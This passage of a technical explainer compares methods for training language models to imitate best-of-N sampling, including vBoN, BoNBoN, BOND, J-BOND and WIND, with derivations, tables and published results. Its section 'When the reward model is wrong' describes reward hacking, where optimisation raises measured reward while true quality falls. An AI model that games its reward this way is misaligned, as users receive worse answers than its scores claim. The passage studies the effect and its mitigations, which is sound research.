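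The sample summaries show signs of such errors. At a temperature of 0.75, vBoN described the couple as living together for three years, "with boyfriend of two years", which is impossible. The judge scored it 6.02, the highest of the four summaries at that temperature. At 0.25, best-of-N scored 7.14 even though its summary listed sex among the couple's usual evening activities, which the post never mentions, and broke off mid-sentence. A few examples can't show how common these mistakes are, but a human reader would probably have marked both summaries down.

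Neither experiment used human raters, and both models had fewer than three billion parameters. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

### When the reward model is wrong

A model that imitated best-of-N perfectly would also copy its weaknesses, including its growing tendency to pick overrated responses as N increases. This tendency can lead to reward hacking, where optimization raises the measured reward while true quality falls. Imitation does not avoid the problem because one round of training makes a model only as good as best-of-N itself, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes.

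The effect is easy to see in mathematics problems because each answer is either right or wrong. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, collected 512 responses from each of three models to 1,319 grade-school problems and used a reward model to choose among them. As N grew, the average score of the chosen responses kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then fell.

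The reward model's error on best-of-N outputs can grow with N. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on samples from the reference model. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of any response by at most N, so the mean squared error on its outputs is at most N · ε², and the average error is at most √N · ε. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that, for any N above a small minimum, there are cases where best-of-N falls short of a good alternative by about √N · ε in true reward, up to logarithmic factors.

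A small N has the opposite problem, because the batch may contain no good response. The best N balances the two risks, but Huang and colleagues showed that best-of-N can remain suboptimal even then. Its worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, while the best possible method's shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the error eight times smaller would cut best-of-N's worst-case loss by a factor of four and the best possible method's by a factor of eight.

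Their alternative increases a response's probability only in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold. The method's guarantee does not worsen with more samples. But Sriraman and Block point out that in practice, well-tuned best-of-N mostly matched or beat it, or needed fewer samples for the same performance.

Sriraman and Block's own result, that tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate, does not remove the danger either. They measure the reward model's error as the share of pairs of reference samples that it misorders. On best-of-N's outputs, that share can be up to N times as large. If the model misorders 1% of reference pairs, this worst-case limit reaches 100% at N = 100.

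They propose changing the procedure slightly, by drawing many responses and returning a random one from a fixed top share, such as the best 5%. No response then becomes more than about 20 times as likely as before, however many are drawn. The change lowers measured performance only slightly. At a KL divergence of 3.0 nats, choosing from the top 5% has a win rate of 97.5% under the reward model, compared with 98.1% for best-of-53.

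Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) studied another softer rule in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. It chooses among the N responses at random but favors those with higher rewards. They tested it on a one-billion-parameter model with a strong and a weak reward model, and used another language model to judge true quality. With the weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and the softer rule reduced the damage. Their theory gives only partial support, because it compares upper bounds on the loss, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. The rule also depends on the size of the rewards, so a model trained to imitate it would lose vBoN's insensitivity to reward scale.

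vBoN fixes N during training. A developer who finds that best-of-100 exploits the reward model's mistakes too much can switch to best-of-20 at once, but changing N in vBoN requires retraining. The published experiments give little guidance on choosing N. The sentiment runs went up to N = 512 but could not reveal a decline in true quality, because they used the same reward for training and evaluation. The summarization experiment used only one value of N.

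Schweisthal and colleagues offer a method for choosing N beforehand. It requires measuring the true quality of one response per prompt, plus a pool of reference samples with reward-model scores, which vBoN collects anyway. The method estimates how good best-of-N would be at each N by weighting each measured response by roughly N · F^(N−1). A cautious version picks the N with the largest improvement that the data can support with confidence, or N = 1 if there is none.

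These estimates apply to best-of-N, but a trained model lacks one of best-of-N's safeguards. Best-of-100 can make a one-in-a-billion response at most 100 times more likely, so users will almost never see it. A vBoN model has no such limit. If training raised the probability of that response to 10% and the model otherwise imitated best-of-100 perfectly, its reverse KL to best-of-100 would be only about 1.3 nats, compared with about 94 nats for the untrained reference model. A vBoN model can therefore score well on its own objective and still give one bad response far more often than best-of-N would.

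## Choosing between this method and other ways to imitate best-of-N

Other methods for imitating best-of-N differ from vBoN in where they get their training samples, which loss they minimize, and how the compute they need grows with N. Several of them need no reinforcement learning.

### Supervised training on best-of-N outputs

The simplest method draws N responses to each prompt from the reference model and fine-tunes the model on the best one. Sessa and colleagues identify this as minimizing forward KL. RAFT and Meta's Llama 2, both from 2023, used this method and repeated it over several rounds.

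In the sentiment experiment, Amini and colleagues tried only one round, and their settings may partly explain why the model drifted too far from the reference. The supervised runs used values of N from 10 to 600, while five of vBoN's eleven values were below 10, so only vBoN had very mild targets.

The loss itself also does little to prevent drift. In the earlier example, the model imitates best-of-100 perfectly except that it gives a one-in-a-billion response a probability of 10%. If the reward model ranks this response highest, the reverse KL is about 1.3 nats but the forward KL is only 0.11, even though the divergence from the reference model has risen from 3.6 nats to 5.0. If the reward model ranked the response lower, the reverse KL would be higher, while the forward KL would barely change.

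Gui and colleagues had a different problem with supervised training. Their model barely improved on the reference. They call the method data-inefficient, and a rough calculation supports this. Best-of-8 outputs differ from ordinary reference samples by only 1.2 nats on average. If a typical response has a log-probability of −100, most of the information in each example is ordinary variation in text, unrelated to quality.

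vBoN needs fewer reference samples than supervised training on best-of-N outputs only when N is larger than M, the number of samples vBoN draws per prompt. For 5,000 prompts, supervised training on best-of-100 outputs takes 500,000 samples, while vBoN with M = 200 takes 1,000,000. vBoN must also generate responses throughout training. The reason to prefer it is that it gave better results than supervised training.

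### BoNBoN: learning from the best and worst responses

Supervised training throws away all but one of the N responses. BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, also uses the worst. Its loss is a weighted sum of the supervised loss on the best response and a contrast term:

( log [π_θ(best)/π_ref(best)] − log [π_θ(worst)/π_ref(worst)] − g_N )²

g_N = (N−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1))

The contrast term measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the best response relative to the worst, and compares this with g_N, the average for the BoN distribution. For N = 8, g_N is about 18 nats. Best-of-8 raises the log-probability of the best response by 1.2 nats on average, so the other 17 come from making the worst response less likely.

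A model trained on the contrast term alone can satisfy it by lowering the probability of both the best and worst responses, as long as the worst one's falls further. The lost probability then moves to other responses, which tended to be very long in the experiments. The supervised term prevents this by keeping the best response likely.

The contrast term pushes every pair toward the average gap, but under best-of-N the gap varies from pair to pair. The BoN distribution is therefore not quite the optimum of this term, although Gui and colleagues describe it as the optimum of both terms. At N = 2, the BoN distribution has an average contrast loss of 1, while the reference model reweighted by exp(2F) has a loss of 1/3. The practical difference is small in this case. The reweighted model wins 65.7% of comparisons at 0.15 nats, and best-of-2 wins 66.7% at 0.19 nats.

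The BoNBoN experiments used N = 8 and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with Reddit summaries and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. BoNBoN had a better trade-off between win rate and drift from the original model than DPO and IPO, a related contrastive method, whether those trained on the original preference data or on the same best and worst responses as BoNBoN. Where DPO or IPO matched its win rate, their average response length could nearly double. The value of g_N from the formula worked consistently well, so developers don't have to search for one. However, the same reward model labeled the training data and judged the results, and the comparison included no reinforcement learning method.

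BoNBoN did much worse in the vBoN sentiment experiment, where few of its runs were on the Pareto front. One likely reason is the range of N. At N = 512, g_N is about 3,480 nats, an extreme target for a short movie review. The sentiment experiment also had only 5,000 prompts, while Gui and colleagues trained on more than 100,000 dialogues. BoNBoN is therefore a reasonable choice when N is small and there are plenty of prompts, but the evidence for using it with large N is poor.

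### BOND: mixing the two divergences

BOND, short for best-of-N distillation, is the closest relative of vBoN. Sessa and colleagues derived the BoN distribution independently and call the two formalizations identical. The main difference is the loss. BOND minimizes the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted mix of forward and reverse KL:

(1−w) · KL(π_bon ‖ π_θ) + w · KL(π_θ ‖ π_bon)

Setting w = 1 gives vBoN's reverse KL, and w = 0 gives supervised training on best-of-N outputs, which minimizes forward KL. Any value below 1 prevents a complete collapse, because forward KL is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to a response that best-of-N sometimes returns.

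Sessa and colleagues compared w = 0, 0.5 and 1 on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They started from a fine-tuned T5 model, and the reward measured whether the article supported the summary. The main test used N = 8 and estimated quantiles from 16 reference samples per prompt. The even mix (w = 0.5) reduced both forward and reverse KL, whereas training on only one of them did not. It also raised the average log quantile about as much as training on reverse KL alone, and more than training on forward KL alone. The results for N = 4 and N = 16 were similar.

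This is the closest available test of vBoN's choice of divergence. It suggests that reverse KL is enough if the only goal is a high reward, and that adding forward KL preserves more of the variety in best-of-N's outputs with little or no loss of reward. The evidence comes from one task and small values of N. One sentence in the paper gives the reverse-KL reward as the estimated quantile without the log. This is probably a misprint, because the derivation uses the log. If it isn't, the test used a slightly different objective from vBoN's.

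Another weakness of vBoN is that it needs many reference samples per prompt. In an appendix, Sessa and colleagues addressed this by training a second language model to predict F from the prompt and response, using one reference sample per prompt at each step. BOND performed about as well with these predictions as with direct estimates. Amini and colleagues had proposed a similar idea as future work. This approach removes the need to store samples, but the second model has to be trained and held in memory.

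### Repeating best-of-2

BOND can also reach a large N in small steps. The model learns to imitate best-of-2 sampling from an anchor, a copy of itself from earlier in training. The anchor is then updated to the current model, and the process repeats. Taking the best of two best-of-2 outputs is the same as taking the best of four original samples, so ten rounds amount to best-of-1,024 if the model imitates each round perfectly.

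Sessa and colleagues tested the moving anchor on XSum with n = 2 and n = 4, updating it every 1,000 steps. Ordinary BOND with N = 4, 8 or 16 eventually stopped improving, while the models with moving anchors kept gaining reward. The paper's plot of reward quantiles against KL divergence shows essentially the same trade-off with and without the moving anchor, although the paper calls it "critical for optimal results". The models gained the extra reward by moving further from the reference model, and a larger N would also have moved them further.

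BOND needs few samples at each step, and developers don't have to fix N beforehand. They can save copies of the model during one run and choose among them, though they still have to decide when to stop. vBoN needs a separate run for each N, but it can reuse its stored reference scores across runs, while BOND has to draw new anchor samples as the anchor changes.

### J-BOND and the Gemma models

J-BOND, the practical version, draws one response from the current model and two from the anchor for every prompt at each step. The forward-KL part trains the model on the better of the two anchor responses. The reverse-KL part uses the two-sample reward described earlier, which is −log 16 if the model's response scores lower than both anchor responses and 0 otherwise.

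For a response with quantile F relative to the anchor, the chance of losing to both is (1−F)², so the average reward is −(1−F)² · log 16. By design, this equals log F at the median, but the two can differ elsewhere:

| F | log F | Average J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

J-BOND penalizes terrible responses less than log F does, and it gives almost no incentive to improve responses that are already much better than the anchor's. The moving anchor reduces this second problem, because the model's responses are always compared with those of a recent version of itself.

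J-BOND's anchor moves a small fraction of the way toward the current model at every step, instead of jumping to it at intervals. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open-weight models, this gave the same reward as jumping every 50 steps but with a much lower KL divergence. An optional extra penalty for moving away from the anchor further improved the trade-off between reward and KL on Gemma 2B. J-BOND doesn't require choosing N, but it has other settings to tune: the anchor's speed, the extra penalty and the weight w.

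Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND on Gemma 7B with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, run at four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE at all four. They also report gains in side-by-side comparisons and on public benchmarks. Because J-BOND both imitates best-of-N and uses a moving anchor, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

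Google used J-BOND to train the released models Gemma 1.1 (2B and 7B), RecurrentGemma (2B and 9B) and CodeGemma 1.1, so best-of-N imitation can work in production and at a larger scale than in the vBoN experiments. We can't tell from these models whether J-BOND was better than the alternatives, because nobody released matching models trained with another method.

### WIND: self-play with two samples

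A model can be trained repeatedly to imitate best-of-N sampling from its own latest version. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that this process converges to a Nash equilibrium of a game between two copies of the model, a point at which neither copy can do better by changing its behavior alone. If nothing pulls the model back toward the reference model, it ends up producing only the highest-scoring responses. Mixing some of the reference model back in at every round leads to a less extreme equilibrium.

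Each player's payoff in this game is the average log of its chance of beating the other, minus a KL penalty. WIND (win rate dominance) replaces the log with the plain win rate, which is easier to estimate. For each prompt, it draws two responses from the current model, has a judge pick the better one, and fits the model to the result by regression. A single comparison is a noisy estimate of a response's win rate, but the noise averages out over many prompts. WIND therefore needs no reward quantiles and can work with a judge that only compares pairs.

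WIND's connection to best-of-N has only weak theoretical support. The WIND paper bounds the distance between the equilibria with and without the log, but the bound is useful only when β is far smaller than the reference probability of the best response. With 100 equally likely responses and β = 0.01, the bound is about 308, although the distance can never exceed 2. The bound is uninformative for real text, where any one response is extremely unlikely. In simulations with 100 responses, however, the two equilibria were very close when β was small.

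Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds on 20,000 prompts each. They compared WIND with SPPO, an earlier self-play method, and with a variant of J-BOND. These were the scores after the third round:

| Benchmark | WIND | J-BOND variant | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 77.18 | 76.12 | 74.91 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.31 | 77.36 | 80.86 |
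| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.87 | 65.83 | 65.60 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.20 | 7.78 | 7.91 |

WIND also took less time to run, mainly because it generated fewer responses. The differences on MMLU are too small to matter, and the paper gives no repeated runs for the other benchmarks. The paper also doesn't report KL divergence, so WIND may have scored higher partly by moving further from the original model. It calls vBoN equivalent to BOND and does not test it separately. The two methods share a target, but the XSum results show that the choice of divergence can change the trained model.

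### Regression on reward quantiles

Reward quantiles also allow training on a fixed set of responses, without reinforcement learning or pairs. For long responses, the BoN distribution satisfies

log [π_bon(y)/π_ref(y)] = log N + (N−1) · log F(y)

The right-hand side depends only on N and F, so it gives a numerical target for every response. With N = 4 and F = 0.75, the target is 0.52, so the trained model should make the response about 1.7 times as likely as the reference model does. Under the ordinary KL-constrained objective, the target contains log Z, which is impractical to compute. DPO avoids this problem by training on pairs of responses, where Z cancels.

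Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (Matrenok et al.) trains this way with F itself as the reward, so Z is β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. Like BoNBoN's contrast term, its loss has the weakness of covering only the stored responses, so probability can shift toward other text.

### Keeping best-of-N at inference

Some developers have enough compute to generate several samples per answer and don't need to replace best-of-N. One advantage of keeping it is that when preferences change, best-of-N needs only a new reward model, while the methods above require retraining the language model (*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, 2025).

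Such developers can train the model to do well when best-of-N selects from its outputs. Chow and colleagues call this inference-aware fine-tuning, and later work on max@k likewise optimizes the highest reward among k samples. This kind of training favors varied answers. Suppose a type of problem has two plausible approaches, the first is right for 60% of problems and the second for the rest, and the model can't tell which one a given problem needs. If it can give only one answer, it should always use the first approach. Drawing eight answers that way wouldn't help, because all eight would be right or wrong together. A model that picks an approach at random for each answer is right only half the time with one answer, but with eight answers and a perfect checker, it fails only 0.4% of the time.

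For pass/fail tasks, this goal also shifts training toward harder prompts. If one sample succeeds with probability p, best-of-N succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)^N, whose derivative with respect to p is N(1−p)^(N−1). At N = 8, a small increase in p therefore raises the best-of-N success rate about 90 times as much on a prompt with p = 0.05 as on one with p = 0.5.

vBoN can also be combined with sampling at inference. The best of four responses from a perfect imitation of best-of-16 is equivalent to best-of-64 from the reference model. In practice the gain will be smaller if training with reverse KL has reduced the variety of the model's responses.

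### Which method suits which budget

The methods that target a specific N, together with J-BOND and WIND, have these sampling costs per prompt:

| Method | Before training | Each time training uses the prompt | To reach a larger N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | N reference samples | none | draw more samples |
| BoNBoN | N reference samples | none | draw more samples |
| vBoN | M reference samples | 1 from the model | estimate F more precisely |
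| J-BOND | none | 1 from the model, 2 from the anchor | train for longer |
| WIND | none | 2 from the model | no direct equivalent |

For developers who already run reinforcement learning, the choice between vBoN and J-BOND depends mostly on how often training returns to the same prompts. J-BOND draws two anchor samples each time training visits a prompt, so it takes 16 visits to use as many samples as vBoN with M = 32, and 100 visits to match M = 200. vBoN therefore suits a small, fixed set of prompts, especially if developers want to try several values of N with the same stored scores, while J-BOND suits a large or constantly changing set. If each of vBoN's 10,000 training summaries had come from a different Reddit post, estimating F with M = 200 would have taken two million reference samples, compared with 20,000 anchor samples for J-BOND.

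For teams without the infrastructure for reinforcement learning, BoNBoN at a small N is the best-supported option, and quantile regression is worth trying if they already have scored responses. WIND is the natural choice when the only available judge compares pairs of responses. If the model will answer few queries, ordinary best-of-N takes less compute than any of these methods.

These recommendations rest more on the resources each method needs than on measured quality, because the published comparisons overlap little. Amini and colleagues tested vBoN against BoNBoN and supervised training, but not against BOND. Yang and colleagues tested a J-BOND variant, but neither vBoN nor BoNBoN. Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with vBoN in an appendix, but their main experiments used only REINFORCE as an outside baseline. None of the main experiments compares vBoN, BoNBoN and J-BOND using the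 same starting model, reward model and amount of compute.
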